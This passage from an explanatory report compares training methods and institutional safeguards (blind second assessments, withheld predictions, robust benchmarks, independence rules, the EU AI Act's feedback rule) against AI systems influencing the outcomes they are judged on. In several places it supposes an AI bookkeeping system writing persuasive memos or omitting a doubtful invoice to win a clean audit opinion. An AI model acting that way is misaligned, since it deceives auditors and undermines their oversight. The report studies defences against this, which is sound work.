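The definition of ε also leaves out influence that passes through the decision itself. Suppose a court follows an adviser's recommendation, and the label records whether the verdict matched it. The label can count as fully separated even though the adviser's report produced the verdict. Della Penna acknowledges this limit and relies on other methods, such as joint scoring, to address it. The results are purely mathematical, so they don't show how large ε would be in a real audit or rating committee.

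### Comparing the methods

| Method | What the developer must know about the causal path | What the method gives up | Covers systems that act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled outcomes | Which outcomes the model could have affected | Recent data | Only in training on past records |
| Counterfactual oracle | Whether withheld answers stay hidden | Most of the data, and accuracy after publication | No |
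| Stop-gradient training | Very little | Any forecast of what would happen without it | Not directly |
| Current-reward optimisation | Whether the reward function affects the world directly | Planning for later corrections | Yes |
| Uninfluenceable learning | How feedback relates to the goal, or what a harmless policy would have led to | Some genuine corrections | Yes |
| Path-specific objectives | The full diagram and a sensible default | Credit for legitimate influence on the delicate part | Yes |
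| MONA | Whether approval is independent of results | Good strategies the overseer can't recognise | Yes, except for one-step schemes |
| Joint scoring | Whether all influence passes through one known choice | Reliable forecasts for options nobody tries | No |
| Settlement factorization | Which evidence the report could have affected | Cheap evaluation | Yes, if outside evidence of the work exists |

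The choice for a forecaster depends partly on what its users want to know. A regulator who wants to know what a company's risk would be if nobody reacted to a forecast needs something like a counterfactual oracle, and has to accept having less data. An investor who will hold the company's bonds after publication would do better with stop-gradient training, as long as only one forecast is self-confirming.

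For a system that acts, MONA requires less causal knowledge than path-specific objectives do, and researchers have tested it on language models. But MONA doesn't prevent a bookkeeping system from writing a single persuasive memo, which may be the easiest way to get a clean audit opinion. Path-specific objectives could remove the reward for persuasion, but that would also remove the reward for explaining things well. Rewarding only honest explanations requires someone to check the memo against the company's contracts and bank records.

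## Safeguards in the institutions

Institutions control some things that developers don't. A court can decide which judges see a risk score, and an audit firm can get its evidence from a bank instead of from its client's software. These safeguards require money or time, so an institution needs some idea of how much influence an AI system has before choosing among them.

### Measuring influence

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure of how far a firm can change people's behaviour through its algorithms. They had digital platforms and competition law in mind, but the definition works for any model and any group of people:

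P = max over f of the average over u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here z(u) is the current data about person or company u, z_f(u) is what the data would be if the firm took action f, and dist is a chosen measure of distance. Suppose a vendor of rating software has only two options, each a different update. One would move 10% of companies' grades by one notch, an average change of 0.1 notches. The other would move 20% of grades by one notch and 5% by two, an average of 0.3. The vendor's performative power over grades is the larger average, 0.3 notches.

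Low performative power limits what a firm can gain by steering. Suppose the firm's performative power is P and a one-unit change in the data changes the loss by at most L. A model's loss on today's data is then within LP of its loss on the data it would produce. A firm that trains on today's data therefore misjudges its own choice and the performatively optimal model by at most LP each, so ignoring its influence raises its loss by at most 2LP. Hardt and colleagues prove a more general bound of this kind.

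However, an experiment can test only some of the firm's possible actions, so it gives a lower bound on P. The reassuring argument needs an upper bound. A large measured effect is good evidence of influence, but a small one may only mean that nobody tested an action that would have had a large effect.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured performative power in online search. They wrote a browser extension that rearranges search results, and 85 people used it for five months from September 2023. For each search, the extension hid the page, picked an arrangement at random and displayed it, which took about 40 milliseconds. Someone who repeated a search saw the same arrangement. The researchers discarded each person's first four days, in case knowing about the experiment changed what people clicked. They recorded 56,971 clicks and kept 45,625, almost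 all of them on Google.

Google's top result got 43% of clicks in its usual place, 24% when the extension moved it down one place and about 16% when the extension moved it down two. Ads and shopping boxes added to the effect. A result moved down one place on a page with ads and boxes lost 66% of the clicks it would have got at the top of a page without them. That figure comes from the 3.2% of clicks on pages where Google showed a shopping box.

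Whichever result came first got the most clicks on average. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that each ordering is therefore close to performatively stable, so a search engine that learned from clicks would largely keep the ordering it already had. Relevance still mattered, because Google's first choice got more clicks in the top position than other results did there. The researchers recruited the participants personally, so the exact percentages may not hold for everyone.

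The extension worked without Google's help, and an institution could copy the design without involving its supplier. An audit firm could shuffle the order in which its software lists suspicious invoices and see whether the order changes which ones its staff examine. The firm would learn more slowly, though, because audits are completed far less often than search results are clicked.

### Withheld predictions and blind second assessments

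An institution can measure the system's influence on its assessors more directly by hiding the system's answer in a random sample of cases, as researchers did with risk scores in Dane County. It can instead show the answer to one assessor as usual and have a second assessor judge the same case separately without seeing it.

Suppose assessors who see the system's answer agree with it 85% of the time, and blind assessors agree with it 70% of the time. If assessors were randomly assigned to the two groups, the 15-point difference comes from seeing the answer. Under the earlier formula, in which an assessor either copies or investigates, assessors who see the answers would be copying half of them. A developer who reported 85% as the system's accuracy would be including 15 points that came from the system's influence on the assessors.

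Small samples leave the size of the difference very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 26 points with 100 cases in each group, and narrows to about 11 to 19 points with 1,000 in each.

The difference is also a net figure. A difference of 15 points could mean that exposure moved 20 assessors in 100 toward the system's answer and 5 away from it because those 5 distrust the software. The influence could also be beneficial. Suppose the questions are yes-or-no and exposure changes 15 answers in 100, all toward the system's. If the system was right in 12 of those cases, exposure corrected 12 answers and made 3 wrong. If it was right in only 5, exposure corrected 5 and made 10 wrong. To find out which happened, the institution has to investigate some of the disputed cases more thoroughly than either assessor did.

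Blind assessments can't detect an AI's influence on evidence that both the blind and the ordinary assessors see. Suppose a company's bookkeeping system leaves a doubtful invoice out of the file. An auditor who has read the system's covering memo and a blind auditor who hasn't will both approve the accounts, so comparing their conclusions shows no effect. The same problem arises if the audit firm's own software picked the invoices. The blind auditor would have to draw a separate sample or ask the bank for records directly, which costs much more than rereading a file.

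The comparison can also miss older influence. A judge who doesn't see today's risk score may have used the software for years and learned to assess cases the way it does, or may follow precedents set by judges who saw its scores. And if a low rating has already raised a company's interest costs, an analyst who hasn't seen the rating will correctly find the company weaker.

Withholding deprives some people of whatever the system adds, and a defendant might reasonably object to losing that by lottery. A second assessment leaves the original procedure alone but takes more staff time. It can also produce a file in which one assessor has found against someone and another in their favour, and the institution should decide in advance how to handle such cases.

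Either method also yields better training data. A court that collected blind decisions in 5% of its 20,000 cases a year would have 1,000 labels that the system had not directly influenced. Lee and Zrnic's result on partly independent data suggests that such labels would make retraining more stable even if they were only a modest share of the training data.

### Benchmarks that are expensive to move

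An institution can learn from measurement that it has a problem. It may also be able to change how it calculates the outcome so that influencing the outcome becomes less profitable. Economists have worked this out in most detail for financial benchmarks.

In the World Economic Forum's *How to make financial benchmarks more robust* (2014), Darrell Duffie and Piotr Dworczak explain their theory of an administrator who combines the prices and sizes of trades into one benchmark. Honest prices are noisy signals of the true value. Some traders also hold contracts that depend on the benchmark, so they may trade at a false price, and at a loss, to move it. The administrator chooses how much weight to give trades of each size to minimize the benchmark's average squared error once traders have responded to the weights.

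As a simplified example of the trade-off, suppose a benchmark combines the average prices of two groups of trades, each with an error variance of 1. Distorting the large trades is too expensive for anyone, but distorting the small ones is cheap, and more profitable the more weight they get. If their weight is w, a manipulator shifts their average price by 2w. This moves the benchmark by 2w², so its average squared error is w² + (1 − w)² + 4w⁴.

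| Weight on small trades | Error from noise | Error from manipulation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

The administrator could stop all manipulation by ignoring small trades, but that would discard half the honest information and make the benchmark less accurate than if the administrator had done nothing about manipulation. Duffie and Dworczak find the same in their full model, where the most accurate benchmark allows some manipulation even when the administrator could eliminate it.

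In *Robust benchmark design*, Duffie and Dworczak (2021) also find that the smallest trades should get almost no weight, because a false price on a small trade costs so little. The weight should rise with size and then level off, so that a trader with a very large stake can't dominate the result. But this gives traders a reason to split their orders. If the weight stops rising at 10 units, a single trade of 40 units counts as 10, but four trades of 10 count as 40. The working paper version shows that if the administrator can't detect or deter splitting, the best linear unbiased benchmark is the ordinary volume-weighted average price, which splitting doesn't affect. The 2021 paper adds that only one linear benchmark is robust to a certain form of collusion between traders.

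The model assumes that the administrator can't fine anyone or discard a price for looking odd, and that the cost of manipulation depends on how far the trader distorts the price. These assumptions matter a great deal outside financial markets. Hernando-Veciana (2025), in *Optimal Benchmark Design under Costly Manipulation*, adds a fixed cost for each altered price. If the cost depends only on the size of the distortion, the mean is the best of the benchmarks he considers. If it depends only on the number of altered prices, the median is best. If it depends on both, the best choice, at least when all the honest prices are equal, is a trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values.

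Most of the difficulty in heating a thermometer is in reaching it, so a large change takes little more effort than a small one. Moving Bitcoin's price by buying it is less like this, since a bigger move costs more. Using the median of several thermometers protects against tampering with one of them. If five thermometers around Paris read 17°C and someone heats one to 22°C, the mean rises to 18°C but the median stays at 17°C. Moving the median would require heating three. A majority vote on a panel of judges gives similar protection against a bribe to one of them.

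Nobody has tested this theory on audit evidence, but the reasoning about small trades applies to it fairly naturally. An AI system can easily write a reassuring memo, so an auditor should give such a memo little weight. Faking a payment from a real customer's bank account is much harder.

### More sources and more time

A median protects against one false reading only if the sources are independent. If all five thermometers send their data through one computer, an intruder who breaks into that computer can change all five readings. Assessors who rely on the same language model have a similar weakness.

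Extra sources are also expensive. France requires companies that publish consolidated accounts to appoint two auditors, and studies have found mixed evidence on whether this improves the audits. Sources also differ for legitimate reasons. The median of five weather stations is harder to falsify than the reading at Charles de Gaulle airport, but it doesn't measure the temperature at the airport, which a pilot would still need.

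A longer settlement window makes a brief push on the price less effective, as Polymarket's switch to a 60-second average showed. But the average includes older prices, so it can differ from the closing price. If price changes are random, the difference for a 60-second average is typically about a quarter of the price's move over five minutes. Making the window four times as long cuts the effect of a fixed push to a quarter and doubles this difference. The difference matters little for a bet, but more to someone who has to buy currency at the closing price and wants the benchmark to match it.

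How the administrator weights the window also matters. According to FOW's *Safeguarding Bitcoin benchmarks*, the company CF Benchmarks divides its window into partitions and weights them equally, so a burst of large trades affects only one partition. Equal weighting and volume weighting address different threats. Equal weights limit the effect of a single burst, but they make a quiet partition easier to manipulate, because a small trade there can count as much as a large one in a busy partition.

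Delayed settlement gives people time to notice a false record before anyone acts on it. Polymarket would not have had to pay out on the edited map of Myrnohrad if it had waited a few days. The delay ties up money, but holding $14 million for 30 days at 5% interest costs only about $58,000. An AI developer could likewise hold new outcomes for 90 days before training on them, though its model would then be three months behind. Delay is a much bigger problem for a defendant waiting in jail.

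Some errors take longer to emerge, so institutions also need a way to reopen decisions. In American federal courts, a losing party generally has up to a year to ask the court to set aside a civil judgment because of new evidence or an opponent's fraud, but there is no fixed deadline for challenging a judgment over fraud on the court itself. Reopening decisions makes them less dependable for everyone who has relied on them. It also gives people another way to try to influence the record, as Emanuel Fabian found when bettors wanted him to change an accurate report. An AI developer that wants to use corrected decisions needs to record which labels it used to train each version of its model.

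### Rules that keep roles apart

All these methods assume that the people who run the institution want an honest answer. The law is meant to protect that motive by separating assessors from those who benefit from the assessment. These are the main rules as of late 2026.

| Rule | Main requirement | In force in December 2026? | Does it stop one AI supplier serving both sides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor independence (US and EU) | An auditor may not keep a client's books | Yes | No, unless the supplier belongs to the auditor's network |
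| Conflict rules for rating agencies (US and EU) | An agency may not advise a company on its finances and then rate it | Yes | No, unless the supplier is part of the agency's group |
| EU benchmark rules | Administrators must manage conflicts and use real transactions where possible | Yes, for a narrower set of benchmarks since January 2026 | No, but administrators remain responsible for work they outsource |
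| Appeals | A higher court can correct legal errors and some factual ones | Yes | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 15(4) | Developers must limit harmful feedback loops in high-risk systems that keep learning | No | No |

The American auditor rule comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which also bars auditors from designing a client's financial information systems, since they would be checking their own work. Evidence that selling other services corrupts auditors is weaker than one might expect. A 2002 study by Mark DeFond, K. Raghunandan and K. R. Subramanyam found no significant link between fees for those services and auditors' willingness to issue going-concern warnings.

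The evidence is better for changing who chooses and pays the auditor. In a 2013 paper, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues described an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. Factories normally hired and paid their own auditors. In the experimental group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the legal limit, and the factories they inspected then polluted less. The experiment made these changes together, so it doesn't show how much each one helped, but it is still encouraging for blind second assessments because the rechecks were a form of them.

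The rules for rating agencies separate the staff who rate a company from those who negotiate its fees. But companies still pay for their ratings, and the leniency that Herpfer and Maturana found stayed largely stable from 2001 to 2016, so there is little evidence here that the rules of that period worked. The American ban on sales staff taking part in ratings took effect only in 2015, so this finding is of little use in judging it.

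After the LIBOR scandal, regulators moved lenders from banks' estimates to rates based on actual transactions. In *Benchmarking benchmarks*, Brugler, Khomyn and Putniņš (2025) found that the replacements were less noisy than the old rates in four out of five currencies. The dollar replacement was considerably noisier, and they estimate that this noise moved billions of dollars between the parties to contracts. They show that drawing on a wider market and using a trimmed mean would reduce the noise. Their study measures accuracy, so it doesn't show how much manipulation the reform prevented.

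Appeals are harder to evaluate. American federal appeals courts reverse fewer than one decision in ten, which could mean that trial courts are usually right or that appeals courts defer to them too much. An appeal exposed the invented cases in *Shahid v. Esaam*. But appeals courts mostly accept the trial court's findings of fact, so they are better placed to catch a false citation than a misleading selection of evidence. An appeal also provides less protection if clerks at both courts use the same model.

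### The AI Act's rule on feedback loops

Of these rules, only Article 15 of the EU's AI Act explicitly addresses feedback. It requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to "eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of possibly biased outputs" affecting the system's later inputs (European Commission, *Article 15*). They must also address any remaining feedback loops with suitable measures.

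This rule was due to apply to many systems from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. So there is no evidence yet on whether the rule works.

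The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses also has gaps. Some entries in Annex III apply only to natural persons, a limit that the *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) discuss. The list includes scoring a person's creditworthiness, but not rating a company or auditing its accounts. It covers courts better. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* page gives systems that draft judgments as an example of high-risk AI, but software that helps a litigant's lawyer write to the same judge doesn't fall under that entry.

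Another gap concerns systems that are retrained only periodically. According to *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the feedback rule applies specifically to systems that learn online, meaning they keep updating as new data arrive. Much of the feedback in credit scoring or schools is slower, because the model stays fixed while people use it and the developer trains a replacement on the results a year later. The paper argues that developers of such systems may still have to address feedback under Article 15's general requirement of appropriate accuracy. That requirement offers limited help, since an assessor who copies a system's answers raises its measured accuracy.

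None of these rules forbids an independent supplier from selling the same model to a company and its auditor, or to a litigant and the court. Legislators wrote most of them for firms whose staff might favour a client. A supplier may have no stake in any particular audit, but its model can still give both sides the same blind spot. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, in force since January 2025, comes closer to addressing this problem by requiring financial firms, including rating agencies, to consider whether they depend too heavily on one technology supplier. But it deals with outages and security, and it doesn't cover audit firms.

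An institution could deal with part of this problem by requiring both sides to disclose which models they used. If an audit firm learned that its client had prepared its accounts with the same model the firm uses to check them, it could send a sample to a different model or to a person. Checking a sample would be fairly cheap, though a different model may make some of the same errors.

### What an institution loses by keeping AI out

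Many of these safeguards keep useful information from assessors or slow them down, and the bail studies by Kleinberg, Angelova and their colleagues suggest that the harm could be large. Suppose assessors are right in 80% of cases on their own and 90% with an AI system's help. If an institution that handles 10,000 cases a year banned the system to keep its judgements independent, it would make 1,000 more mistakes a year, and people would wait longer for decisions.

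The best reply is that an institution can find out what AI is doing without keeping it out of every case. Withholding the system's answer in a random 5% of cases would cause about 50 extra mistakes instead of 1,000. Blind second assessments of those 500 cases would cause no extra mistakes but would require 500 more assessments. Without such a sample, the institution would also have trouble knowing whether the 90% figure was still true, because agreement with the system would look good either way. Other safeguards don't restrict the use of AI at all. For example, an auditor can use a model to read ten thousand contracts and still ask the bank directly for the company's balance.

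This reply is weaker for small institutions. An agency that rates 40 very large borrowers a year would get only two blind cases from a 5% sample, so it would need to test a much larger share of its cases or pool results with other agencies. Another problem is that assessors who nearly always work with AI may gradually get worse at working without it. Comparing the system with their blind decisions would then make it look more useful than it is. To keep the comparison fair, the institution would have to give some staff regular practice without AI and accept that their work takes longer.
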